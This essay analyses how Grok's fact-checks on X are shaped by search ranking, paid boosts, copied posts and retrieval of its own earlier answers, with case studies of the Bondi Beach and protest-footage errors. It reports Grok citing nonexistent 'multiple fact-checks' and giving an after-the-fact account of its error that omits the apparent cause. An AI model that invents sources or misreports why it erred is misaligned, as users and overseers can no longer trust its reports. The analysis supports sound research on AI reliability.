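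Even so, Latest has a clear advantage once corrections have begun to appear. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 posts about the bridge appeared in the last hour, including 25 of the 30 corrections. If the ten newest posts are like a random sample from that hour, the chance that they contain no correction is about 25%, compared with 74% for ten posts chosen at random from all 1,000. People often ask Grok hours after the opening post, when a correction has had time to spread.

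In the first minutes, a Latest search finds nothing better than the rumour itself. Its top results also cover very little time when many people are posting about a subject. If people are posting about an explosion 100 times a minute, the newest ten posts cover six seconds, and a witness's post from an hour ago is 6,000 posts down the list. Grok can find that post with Latest only if it searches the right time window, which requires some idea of when the event happened.

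Top has the opposite weakness. An earlier edition of X's *Search result FAQs* says that older posts can appear above newer ones because the algorithm rates them as particularly relevant. A popular post that was accurate at 9 a.m., such as "police have not confirmed any deaths", may still rank first at noon, after the police have confirmed two. Grok can avoid the error if it compares each post's time with the question's, but the search also has to return the newer post.

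### Paid verification

Paid verification affects replies, feeds and search results in different ways, and X has been clearest about replies. Fortune (2023) reported in October that the most expensive plan, Premium+, came with the "largest boost for your replies". When Grok fetches a thread, this boost may change only the order in which it receives the replies, because xAI counts "every post of a fetched thread", which suggests that the function returns whole threads. The boost would matter more in a system that shortened long threads, since the replies at the bottom would be cut first.

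Twitter's 2023 feed code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out. A higher score only moves a post up a list, so the number of extra readers depends on what else is on the list and can't be inferred from the multiplier. JOPR's account of the 2026 feed code describes five adjustments made after the main score, none of which depends on whether the author pays. However, the blogger worked through a very large body of code with the help of AI, and may have missed an advantage that still exists.

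In November 2022 Musk said subscribers would get "Priority in replies, mentions & search", which he called essential to defeating spam and scams. The company repeated the promise in December, but The Verge (2022) noticed that the updated list of features mentioned only priority in conversations, not search. X's description of its search system includes a separate part of the index for posts from X Premium. X doesn't explain there how the system uses that part, and the published formula has no term for payment. Paying authors may have an advantage in Top, but X hasn't disclosed how large it is, if it exists.

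Comparing the reach of paid and unpaid accounts can't fill this gap. Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025) analysed more than 18 million posts to see how a subscription affects their performance. But subscribers are likely to post more often, and many had large followings before they subscribed, so the two groups' reach could differ even if subscribing gave no boost. The analysis also covers posts of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to breaking news.

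Besides paying, X subscribers must confirm a phone number and meet other conditions to get the checkmark, according to the company's Premium FAQ. These requirements make it more expensive to run a thousand fake accounts, so Musk's argument about spam has some merit. But a search boost for subscribers would still favor people who pay, whether or not they know anything about the bridge.

### Payments for attention

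X also shares revenue with some of the people who post. When X introduced a $3 subscription in 2023, Fortune noted that the plan included neither the checkmark nor revenue sharing, so users needed a higher tier to earn money. The effect of revenue sharing depends on its exact terms, which X can change, but wherever payments rise with the attention a post gets, they reward covering the news in ways that attract attention.

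One person who sees the first claim about the bridge might repost it at once with a siren emoji. Another might call the sheriff's office, wait forty minutes for an answer, and then post that the bridge is closed for repairs. By then, the first post would have had forty minutes to gather replies and reposts, and many people would have lost interest. If X pays for attention, the first person probably earns more, even if both posts eventually reach the same number of people who care about the bridge.

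Users who check a claim before posting it may also do the work and end up with nothing to post, a risk they avoid by posting it unchecked. Someone who posts fifty rumours a day needs only one or two to become popular. This can fill the evidence pool with early, confident and unchecked posts even if nobody intends to deceive.

The payments and the ranking can reinforce each other. Replies to an early post raise its engagement score, the higher score may put the post in front of more searchers, and their replies raise the score again. A subscription may also move the author's replies up in other people's threads, where more readers will find the account. All of this applies to true claims as well as false ones, so an accurate report from the scene and the reporter who posted it benefit in the same way.

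### What engagement is good for

Grok should not ignore likes entirely. Much of what people and automated accounts post on X is spam, advertising or noise, and most of it gets no response, so requiring a little engagement removes a great deal of it with almost no downside. Without this rule, Grok would read posts that use the name of the bridge to sell cryptocurrency. The health score also helps, because it lowers the ranking of posts whose authors many people have blocked or reported for spam.

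Another advantage of popular posts is that more people have had a chance to object. If half a million people have seen a photograph of the fallen bridge, one of them may know that it shows a bridge in another country. If that person replies, Grok can find the reply by fetching the thread. Popular posts are also the most likely to get a Community Note. A post with eleven views may contain the same error without anyone having noticed.

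Government departments, news agencies and famous reporters also tend to do well by this measure, because they start with large audiences and their posts collect likes quickly. For a rumour about a president's death, the ten most popular posts might well include a denial from the White House. Engagement is least useful for local events, where the best-informed people have few followers, and when people have bought or organised the likes.

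Engagement is a better guide to which posts to check than to which posts are true. A post with 40,000 likes deserves a check because many people have seen it, and Grok should read the replies beneath it. But the likes are weak evidence that the post is true, since few of the people who liked it had any way of knowing.

### Choices open to a designer

The simplest improvement would be for Grok to follow its search for posts about the collapse with a second search for posts that deny it, using words such as "fake", "old video", "still open" or "sheriff says". In the example of the 1,000 posts, this could raise the share of corrections in the results from almost nothing to half.

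Paired searches can also make lopsided evidence look evenly split. If the bridge really has fallen, they will return posts from the few people who deny it and an equal number of accurate reports. Paired searches therefore work only if the model judges each post by its content and doesn't treat the number of posts on each side as a measure of support.

Searching by both Top and Latest catches late corrections that Top misses and popular posts that have already left the first page of Latest, but it also brings in more spam and more posts that nobody has had time to challenge. Combined with paired queries, it requires four searches instead of one. At xAI's API price of $5 per 1,000 posts, a search that returns ten posts costs 5 cents and four searches cost 20 cents, excluding the charge for the text the model reads. For 10,000 checks, that is $2,000 instead of $500. xAI advises developers who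 want to spend less to narrow the accounts and dates and allow fewer rounds of searching, but each of these measures makes it easier to miss a correction.

A designer could also ignore engagement and sample posts at random, though this is better suited to finding out what people are saying than whether they are right. Neither of the two documented sort orders is random, so outsiders would have to approximate a random sample by running Latest over a series of short time windows, and rely on the model to include those windows in its queries. The company that owns the index could draw a true random sample, but it would still need about 73 posts per claim to have a good chance of catching one of the 30 corrections. Most of the other posts would be repetitions, and many of the 970 may be copies of a single post, in which case reading more of them adds almost nothing.

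The remaining option is a fixed quota for each type of source. Of every ten posts that Grok reads about the bridge, three might come from public authorities, three from news organisations, two from people who appear to be nearby, and two from anyone. The sheriff's office would then stay in the results however many likes other posts received. An API request takes only one list of chosen accounts, so a developer would need a separate request for each group.

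Somebody also has to draw up those lists and keep them current for every town and subject, and people will dispute who belongs on them. The places for people nearby are the hardest to fill, because few posts carry a location and anyone can claim to be on the scene. If a group has posted nothing useful, its places should stay empty. If the sheriff's office hasn't mentioned the bridge, filling its three places with last week's posts about parking would make the evidence look more official than it is.

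## Counting independent sources instead of posts

The 970 posts saying that the bridge has collapsed would be strong evidence only if many of the people posting had learned of it independently. Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but all copied it from one place.

X makes copying posts very easy. A repost shows someone's post to new readers unchanged, and a quote post adds a comment to it. X links both to the original, so software can recognise them as copies. There is no such link when people paste the text into a new post, reword it or translate it.

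News sites can then make the rumour look confirmed. A local website might publish "Residents report bridge collapse" based on the viral post, and X users might share the article as proof that the post was right. A search of X and the web would return a news report and hundreds of posts agreeing with it, all based on one person's claim.

False reports spread from site to site like this long before Grok. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. But most copying in the news is routine. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs,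 the most common reasons were that both outlets had run the same news agency story (52 pairs) or had the same owner (40). Ten newspapers that run the same agency story count as one source, even if all ten are reliable.

### What a copy is worth

The value of a copied post as evidence is easiest to see in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be false as true, so its probability is 20%. A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a resident would post about a bridge collapse 60% of the time when the bridge had fallen and 20% of the time when it hadn't, the post has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

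Four independent reports with a ratio of 3 give

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/4, or a probability of 81/85 ≈ 95%.

One report and three copies of it give

1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3/4, or a probability of 3/7 ≈ 43%.

A pure copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 because its author would have posted it whether or not the bridge had fallen, so a hundred copies would still leave the claim's probability at 43%. A chatbot that mistook ten copies for ten independent reports would put it above 99.9%.

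Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given the truth. That is, once we know whether the bridge has fallen, learning that one person posted about it doesn't change the probability that another person would.

Many reports fall between a copy and an independent observation. For example, four residents might read the first post and then look at the river from their own windows in bad light. The post may affect what they think they see, but each of their reports still adds some evidence.

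*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for this case. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. The table applies the formula to four reports that agree, with the same starting odds and a ratio of 3.

| Correlation between errors | Four reports are worth | Probability of the claim |
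|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 independent reports | 95% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three such reports that came from one source and agreed, each with a 65% chance of being right. Together they were worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overestimates their value here.

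Nobody can measure the correlation between the errors of four strangers on X, but a designer can try several values and see whether the verdict changes. If the claim looks likely only when the correlation is close to zero, the posts don't justify a confident answer.

### Whether language models discount copies

Experiments from 2026 suggest that many language models don't reliably recognise copies and discount them, so repetitive posts could mislead Grok.

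Metales and colleagues gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number of reports supporting each claim and asked the models whether the claim was true. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | 1 report | 3 identical copies | 10 identical copies | 3 reports in different words | 3 copies, with a note that they are one source |
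|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two small models, Llama and phi4, and telling them that the copies came from one source made no significant difference. Ten copies persuaded them less often than three, and in phi4's case prompt length did not explain the drop. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. This is worrying for X, where each copy usually comes from a different account.

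Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with identical copies, since its acceptance rate rose only from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and people on X often reword what they copy. The note also lowered its acceptance rate too far. It accepted claims 64% of the time when given one report and no note, so it should have accepted claims backed by three copies of one report about as often, but with the note it accepted none. It also rejected true claims that came with the same note.

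In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models real web pages about disputed yes-or-no questions that contradicted their initial answers. Rewording also mattered in this test. In all four models, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer more often than separate documents did. One version of Gemini 2.5 changed its answer 75.6% of the time with paraphrases and 63.7% with separate documents. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen evidence on both sides, although this result was consistent only for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. This is another reason for Grok to search for denials of a claim as well as repetitions.

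Repetition can even outweigh a model's preference for better sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But all 13 switched to the social media version when two users gave the same information against one government source, and they also switched when one user's information appeared twice. When the information appeared once, with both users' names above it, the models stayed with the government source. Repeating the text therefore affected their answers far more than the number of people behind it.

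More encouragingly, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several reports of one trial, even though they could recognise that the reports were connected.

Telling the model to count each source once helps only if someone has first worked out which reports are copies. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four newer models, using 2,976 artificial problems with known correct probabilities. When the reports from each source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they ignored useful evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but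 it improved by about the same amount when the reports were exact copies.

Metales, Naphade, Schuster and Shao did not test Grok, and their experiments used artificial settings or selected documents instead of live posts. Their results don't show how often copied posts mislead Grok, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model to count independent sources.

### Tracing a claim to its origins

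A chatbot or a human checker can trace a claim in five steps. Suppose a search returns 12 posts saying the bridge has collapsed.

1. **Find the earliest post.** Search by time in earlier and earlier windows until nothing more turns up. Here the first post dates from 8.02 a.m.
2. **Group the near-duplicates.** Seven posts, including the one from 8.02, use almost the same sentence. An eighth is in Spanish but misspells the river's name in the same way, so it probably belongs with them.
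3. **Follow links and images to their origin.** Two more posts link to a local news item that relies on the 8.02 post. Another has a dramatic photograph, which an image search finds in a 2019 article about a different country.
4. **Ask who could have known.** The author of the 8.02 post lives far away and, when someone asks, says that he saw the news on Facebook. He is therefore another copier. The twelfth post comes from a driver who has photographed the gap from the east bank.
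5. **Count the origins.** There are at most two, the unknown Facebook post and the driver. The old photograph supports nothing.

If both origins have a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. If the driver also wrote the Facebook post, there is only one origin and the probability is 43%. Counting all 12 posts as independent would have given more than 99.99%. The weight given to the driver's account is a separate judgment, and a clear photograph may well justify a ratio far above 3.

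A chatbot can group posts that repeat the rumour and still use details from the later ones, which may add the name of the road or a link to a police statement. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when researchers publish several articles about one trial. As *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* notes, the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, tells reviewers to link such reports and keep the useful information from each. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes much the same for retrieval systems. The model would receive all the different details in a group, but the group as a whole would have only a limited influence on its answer.

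### Where tracing fails

Tracing can only find posts that are still visible. If the first post is deleted, the earliest remaining copy looks like the origin. If two early copies remain and their wording differs, they may look like two independent sources.

Private channels cause the same problem. Thirty people in a neighbourhood WhatsApp group might read one message and each write a post about it. Their posts would appear within minutes of each other, in different words and from real local accounts. Nothing on X would show that the posts had a common source.

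Posts may also share a public source outside X. If 20 reporters attend a press conference and post that the police chief has confirmed two deaths, they are 20 good witnesses to what the chief said, but only one source for the number of deaths. The same applies to people posting about the same police radio channel or television broadcast.

All these failures inflate the count of independent origins. Grouping similar posts can also make the count too low, if two people independently use the same obvious words, such as "the bridge is down". But undetected copying is probably more common on X, so a checker should usually treat the count as a maximum.

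### Estimating copying from data

Computer scientists worked on this problem well before language models. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) tried to find the true values when websites disagreed about facts such as where a researcher works. They estimated which sites had copied from others based on the answers the sites shared.

A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct claim. Two careful sources often agree because both are right. But there are many ways to be wrong, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

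Their equations show how large the difference can be. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.004. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, these probabilities rise to 0.768 and about 0.161. A shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, compared with only 1.2 for a shared correct answer.

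Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing who is copying. Dong and colleagues start with rough estimates of both and update each in turn until the answers stop changing. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Accounting for copying leaves one wrong, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects that one too.

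A source suspected of copying can still count as part of a vote, since it may have checked some facts itself. Dong and colleagues calculate that three agreeing sources should count as 2.08 votes if any two of them have a 40% chance of being connected and a copier copies 80% of its answers.

On X, this method could compare accounts' histories. If two accounts have posted the same five false reports in the past month, the next rumour they both share probably counts as one source. The method can do little with new accounts, which have no history, and it was designed for facts that rarely change. Two accounts that give the same outdated death toll may have made the mistake separately. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extended version, which treats a common error as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

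Software can also compare the posts themselves. Metales and colleagues first tried a standard test for shared runs of words, which detected 92% of lightly edited news articles but none of the 600 that language models had rewritten. They then treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and numbers were missing from the earlier one. This method caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when phi4 had also added made-up details.

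The second test was much worse at finding ordinary human copying. When journalists rewrote the same agency story or press release, they usually added facts of their own, and the test caught only 17% of these cases. It would also need changes for X, because it automatically counts any text with no names or numbers as a copy, so a witness's post such as "It's gone, I'm looking at it" would be excluded from the evidence.

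Even a good detector is likely to miss at least one copy when there are many. If it misses each copy with a probability of 8%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%. A missed copy looks like a second source, so anyone could exploit these misses by flooding X with posts. In practice, the misses may cluster. When Metales and colleagues made 20 sets of ten rewrites, their second test missed at least one copy in only 15% of the sets.

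Removing copies before phi4 read the evidence greatly reduced the share of false claims it accepted. In a test with real articles into which Metales and colleagues had inserted claims, it accepted 67% of reworded false claims when it saw every report and 14% when it saw one report from each group. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by ten points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

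### The Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, tackled one of them and took his gun. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* puts this at about 6.45 p.m. and says a video of it was circulating on X about an hour later.

That evening, an article on a website called The Daily gave the man's name as Edward Crabtree. The article was on X by 9.46 p.m., according to Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025). The website's address resembled that of a real news outlet, The Daily Aus, but its owner had registered it that day. The site had only one other article, and its writers appeared nowhere else online. By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had identified al-Ahmed and experts had called the website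 fake.

Startup Daily dates Grok's first reply about Crabtree to 12.25 a.m. In it, Grok called him a "43-year-old IT professional and senior solutions architect" who had disarmed the gunman. Grok repeated the story to several people over the next hour or so. It then began to hedge between the two names, and later called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news", but it was still occasionally giving the false name at 4 a.m. Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that Grok's answers gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when the publication asked how the errors had happened.

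The false name came from the fabricated page. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced it there for the news agency AAP the day after the attack. The German broadcaster DW found the claim in numerous social media posts and also traced it to the page. Because the name was invented, any source that gave it as the hero's name was almost certainly repeating the page, directly or through others.

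How the name reached Grok is less clear. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, says that Grok cited the fabricated article. Startup Daily also says that Grok relied on the website at first, but notes that the chatbot's answers rarely name a source. The article falsely claimed that the bystander had pinned the gunman down and that police had arrived within minutes. Grok's first reply also described him pinning the gunman until police arrived. This shared error suggests copying, but Grok could have got it from the article itself or from an X post that summarised the article.

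The thread itself is a third route by which the claim could have reached Grok. In one exchange, a user told others that the hero was an IT professional named Edward Crabtree, then replied to that post with "@grok who's edward crabtree?" Grok could have read the claim in the post above the question. The question could also have led Grok to search for the name, and the results would have been mostly copies of the hoax and attempts to debunk it, because only the hoax had connected that name with the attack. The post that prompted Grok's first known reply no longer exists. Only the company's records from that night could show which route mattered and whether Grok's own earlier replies contributed to its relapses.

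The true name had been public for more than an hour by the time of that first reply. Tracing would have reduced all the posts about Crabtree to one origin, a website less than a day old. It might also have reduced the posts about al-Ahmed to one, the report by 7News, so counting alone would not have settled which name was true. But tracing would have forced an easy comparison between those two origins.

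AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reported that Grok also described the real video of the attack as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. None of these reports traces that error to another post or page, so counting sources would probably not have prevented it.

### When many witnesses are real corroboration

A burst of similar posts can come from independent witnesses rather than circular reporting. If a bridge falls at rush hour, dozens of people may post about it within minutes because they all saw it. Ten such witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 and independent errors, would raise the odds that the report is true from 1:4 to nearly 15,000:1. A checker who counted them as one source would discard most of this evidence.

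Real witnesses usually add details that earlier posts don't contain. One may mention a blue lorry on the west side, while another posts a photograph from the east bank that shows the same lorry. These details are much more useful when they can be checked against each other, because a person or a language model can easily make up a detail. Original pictures from different angles are especially hard to explain by copying.

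Posts from the first two minutes, by people who don't follow one another, are less likely to be copies than posts from two hours later. An account that has posted about the town's schools and traffic for years is more likely to belong to someone nearby. Small disagreements are normal, so ten posts that give the same unusual estimate of the number of cars should raise more suspicion than ten that differ.

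Witnesses can still make the same mistake. If 50 people hear a loud bang in a shopping centre and post that there has been a shooting, their posts are strong evidence of a bang but much weaker evidence of a shooting, because a falling metal shelf could have misled them all.

So the checker has to ask what each witness could have known. Many people on Bondi Beach could have seen a man take a gun from an attacker, and the video supported their accounts, but few would have known his name. Fifty more videos of the struggle would have made the event more certain, but they would not have been evidence that the man was Edward Crabtree.

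## Keeping the chatbot's own earlier answers out of the evidence

Suppose a user asks Grok about the bridge at 9 a.m., when X has little except the rumour, and Grok replies that the bridge has probably collapsed. The user quotes the answer in a new post and adds "Grok confirms it". Others post screenshots or paraphrase the verdict without the "probably". At 11 a.m. someone else asks, and the search returns some of these posts. If the model treats them as evidence, it is using its first answer to support its second, a problem called self-retrieval.

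Tracing all of these posts would lead back to the original rumour, because Grok had no first-hand evidence about the bridge. But they are easier to mistake for independent support than ordinary copies are, because they look like the result of a check.

Like any other copy, an earlier answer adds no evidence, even when it was right, because Grok based it on posts and articles that a later search can usually retrieve directly. The exception is an answer based on a source that has since disappeared, such as a deleted post. Even then, the useful thing to keep is a record of the post rather than the verdict.

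### What Grok searched for in July 2025

The best evidence that Grok can pick up its own earlier output is a statement from xAI that Willison (2025) reproduced. xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when people asked for one. Its searches found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the company called the results undesirable.

Grok has also sometimes looked for its own past statements when asked for an opinion, without anyone telling it to. One user asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported, Israel or Palestine, and posted a screenshot of the steps, which Willison reproduced. Grok searched X for posts on the subject from the @grok account, reported finding no recent ones, searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict", and answered "Palestine". In the run that Willison recorded, Grok 4 got the same question,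 searched Elon Musk's posts, and answered "Israel". Two runs can't show that the searches determined the answers, since Grok's answers vary anyway.

The empty search result is odd. People called on Grok 2.3 million times in one week that June, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, and some of the replies must have mentioned the conflict. The query may have been too narrow, or X may have left the account's replies out of the results, but the trace doesn't show which happened. If X does leave them out, the chatbot already can't retrieve its own earlier answers through this kind of search.

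xAI responded by adding two instructions to Grok's system prompts. The one about relying on its own analysis also ruled out the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The other covered questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. It said that outside sources on these subjects "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching for them. The company later added the words "even when asked".

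These questions were all about identity and opinion, where a model might reasonably treat its past statements as relevant. A question about whether a bridge has fallen gives it no reason to do so. The wording mattered even for opinion questions. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments. Most fact-check requests use an impersonal form such as "is this true?", so the July searches are weak evidence of how Grok handles them.

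Some factual questions refer to the chatbot's earlier answers, for example "you said yesterday that this was fake". The first instruction covers that case if "beliefs" includes verdicts. Neither instruction covers how the model should treat a stranger's post that quotes Grok.

### How an answer returns

The July trace includes a search for @grok's posts, but there is no public record of such a search during a fact-check. An ordinary search could still return Grok's posts. A Top search is unlikely to, since half of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer. A Latest search is more likely to, because it ignores popularity. The greater risk with Top is that it returns a well-known account's post that quotes Grok and has thousands of likes.

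A fetched thread is a more direct route, because it includes the replies, and Grok's answers are replies. xAI's documentation therefore shows how earlier answers can reach the model, but not whether they change a verdict. A popular thread may contain many earlier answers. Al Jazeera found 434 replies that tagged Grok under one post by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. In nearly 68% of them, users asked whether his photographs were authentic or asked for background on the events.

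People post screenshots of Grok's answers, but it is unknown whether the public bot reads them. Even a text-only search would return what the user wrote above the screenshot, which may state the verdict more bluntly than Grok did. People also post paraphrases, which the bot could read without processing images and which don't link to the original answer. There is no public evidence that Grok has used one in a fact-check.

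News coverage of a chatbot's answer has been used as evidence in its later answers. In October 2025, Grok began citing BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, after the team had exposed one of Grok's errors, and this improved its answers. But it could do harm if Grok cited a website that had reported "Grok says video is old" without checking the video.

Community Notes may become another way for the chatbot's own output to enter the evidence, since Grok drafts some of them. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes the scheme.

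### Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, on 27 October 2025. Grok writes many of its articles and adapts others from Wikipedia. When Grok finds a Grokipedia article, it may therefore be reading text by its own family of models, in a form that looks like a reference work.

Some of that text is based on even earlier Grok answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles in the three days after the launch. They found 232 citations of posts by @grok, compared with none in Wikipedia, and 1,050 links to Grok conversations that users had shared. One of these links supports a sentence about how the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt handled a food contamination scandal. In the linked conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". The Grokipedia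 sentence omits that caveat.

Grokipedia rarely cites Grok's posts and conversations. Other figures in the paper imply that it had roughly 40 million citations, of which these make up about three in every 100,000. It cites material by ordinary internet users much more often. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that such material accounted for 6.59% of Grokipedia's citations and 1.35% of Wikipedia's in the samples it compared. A rumour from X could enter Grokipedia through these citations without Grok having judged it first.

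Agreement between Grokipedia and Wikipedia isn't confirmation either. Triedman and Mantzarlis cite an Indian power station that both encyclopedias describe as "Commissioned on 1996". The shared grammatical mistake suggests copying, although the Grokipedia article doesn't credit Wikipedia.

It is unknown whether Grok uses Grokipedia to check posts on X. The citation counts that Yan and colleagues collected don't show whether it does, because the conversations they studied ended in the month Grokipedia appeared. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that other companies' chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, cite it. Grokipedia is probably a minor source for breaking news. Its articles stopped changing for about five months in 2026, so any error they contained in April was still there in August.

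### The National Guard photographs

On 9 June 2025, Newsom posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor during their deployment to Los Angeles. The photographs were real, and the San Francisco Chronicle had published them the same day. Within minutes, users on X and Facebook claimed that they were AI-generated or came from somewhere else, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. Some users then asked Grok about them, so the first doubts didn't come from its answers.

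The more specific claim, that the photographs showed the American evacuation of Kabul in 2021, seems to have come from a different chatbot. Dirks (2025), writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, traced it to an X user who posted an answer from ChatGPT. That post got 214,300 views in two days. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, found a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer with the same dates among the earliest replies to Newsom. The answer named Kabul's airport and a military image archive, but a search of the archive found neither photograph. The user who posted the screenshot later withdrew the claim.

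Grok also linked the photographs to the 2021 evacuation. In another answer, it said that a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, couldn't find the exact source. Al Jazeera reports that a user posted a screenshot of this answer with the words "You're sharing fake photos". But you would expect a search to find no earlier copies of new photographs, so the screenshot was, if anything, evidence for Newsom.

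Those who repeated the chatbots' answers were mostly ordinary X users, including one who made a video about a screenshot of such an answer. Sources differ on what Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, posted. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, she shared the claim about Afghanistan, but the post that Dirks quotes instead called the picture "an AI photo". That post had 341,000 views in two days, more than the ChatGPT post.

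Grok may have read the ChatGPT answer, or posts repeating it, before giving its own, or it may have made the same bad guess from the same pictures. If Grok had repeated ChatGPT's invented date for the photographs, 19 August 2021, copying would be likely. Tuquero and Al Jazeera report only that Grok linked the photographs to Afghanistan in 2021, which is too general to show whether it copied. There is no evidence that Grok's later answers drew on its first ones, and it corrected itself after some hours. Two days later, a user still insisted that the photographs came from Afghanistan and accused Grok of being "full of it".

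Blocking only Grok's own answers would have left the ChatGPT screenshot in the evidence pool. A filter should cover answers from any chatbot, because the others had no firsthand evidence about the troops either.

### The "No Kings" footage

On 18 October 2025, MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a large crowd in Boston at a "No Kings" protest against Trump. Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was from 2017. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra reported on BBC Verify's live page that the error appeared to come from a proposed Community Note under one copy of the video. An AI contributor had written the note, and raters had not approved it. None of the note's three links showed that the footage was old.

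The first error therefore probably came from an outside source. Pro-Trump influencers then spread it by sharing screenshots of both the note and Grok's answer. *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017* (Thompson, 2025) describes a post that accused MSNBC of historic fraud and included a picture of the note in the corner of the video, with the line "Not shown on X" still in it.

It is harder to say who relied on Grok. Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of passing off a video from 2017 as new, in a post that later disappeared. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (2025) attributes the post to Grok's answers, while Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) attributes it to screenshots of the note. Cruz gives no source in the words PolitiFact quotes, and his office didn't respond in time for PolitiFact's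 article.

The same doubt applies to Suzanne Downing, a commentator in Alaska whose video about the footage was shared more than 700 times. Cole (2025) says in *Case history of a Suzanne Downing lie* that she based the video on Grok's false claims. Downing credited "awesome people on X" and Community Notes. But she also named the programme that had supposedly first shown the footage, which the note doesn't mention. She must have had another source for that detail, which could have been Grok, a post repeating Grok, or something else.

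That's Nonsense reports that Grok also referred to "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist. A loop could produce this mistake if Grok took posts repeating its verdict for separate checks, but Grok could equally have invented the fact-checks. The simplest explanation for the repeated wrong answers is that the note was still there and Grok kept reading it. Grok changed its answer after a BBC journalist posted better evidence. Cole also quotes Grok's own explanation, which attributes the error to a resemblance to archive footage and doesn't mention the note. That explanation is a poor guide to what happened because Grok generated it afterwards.

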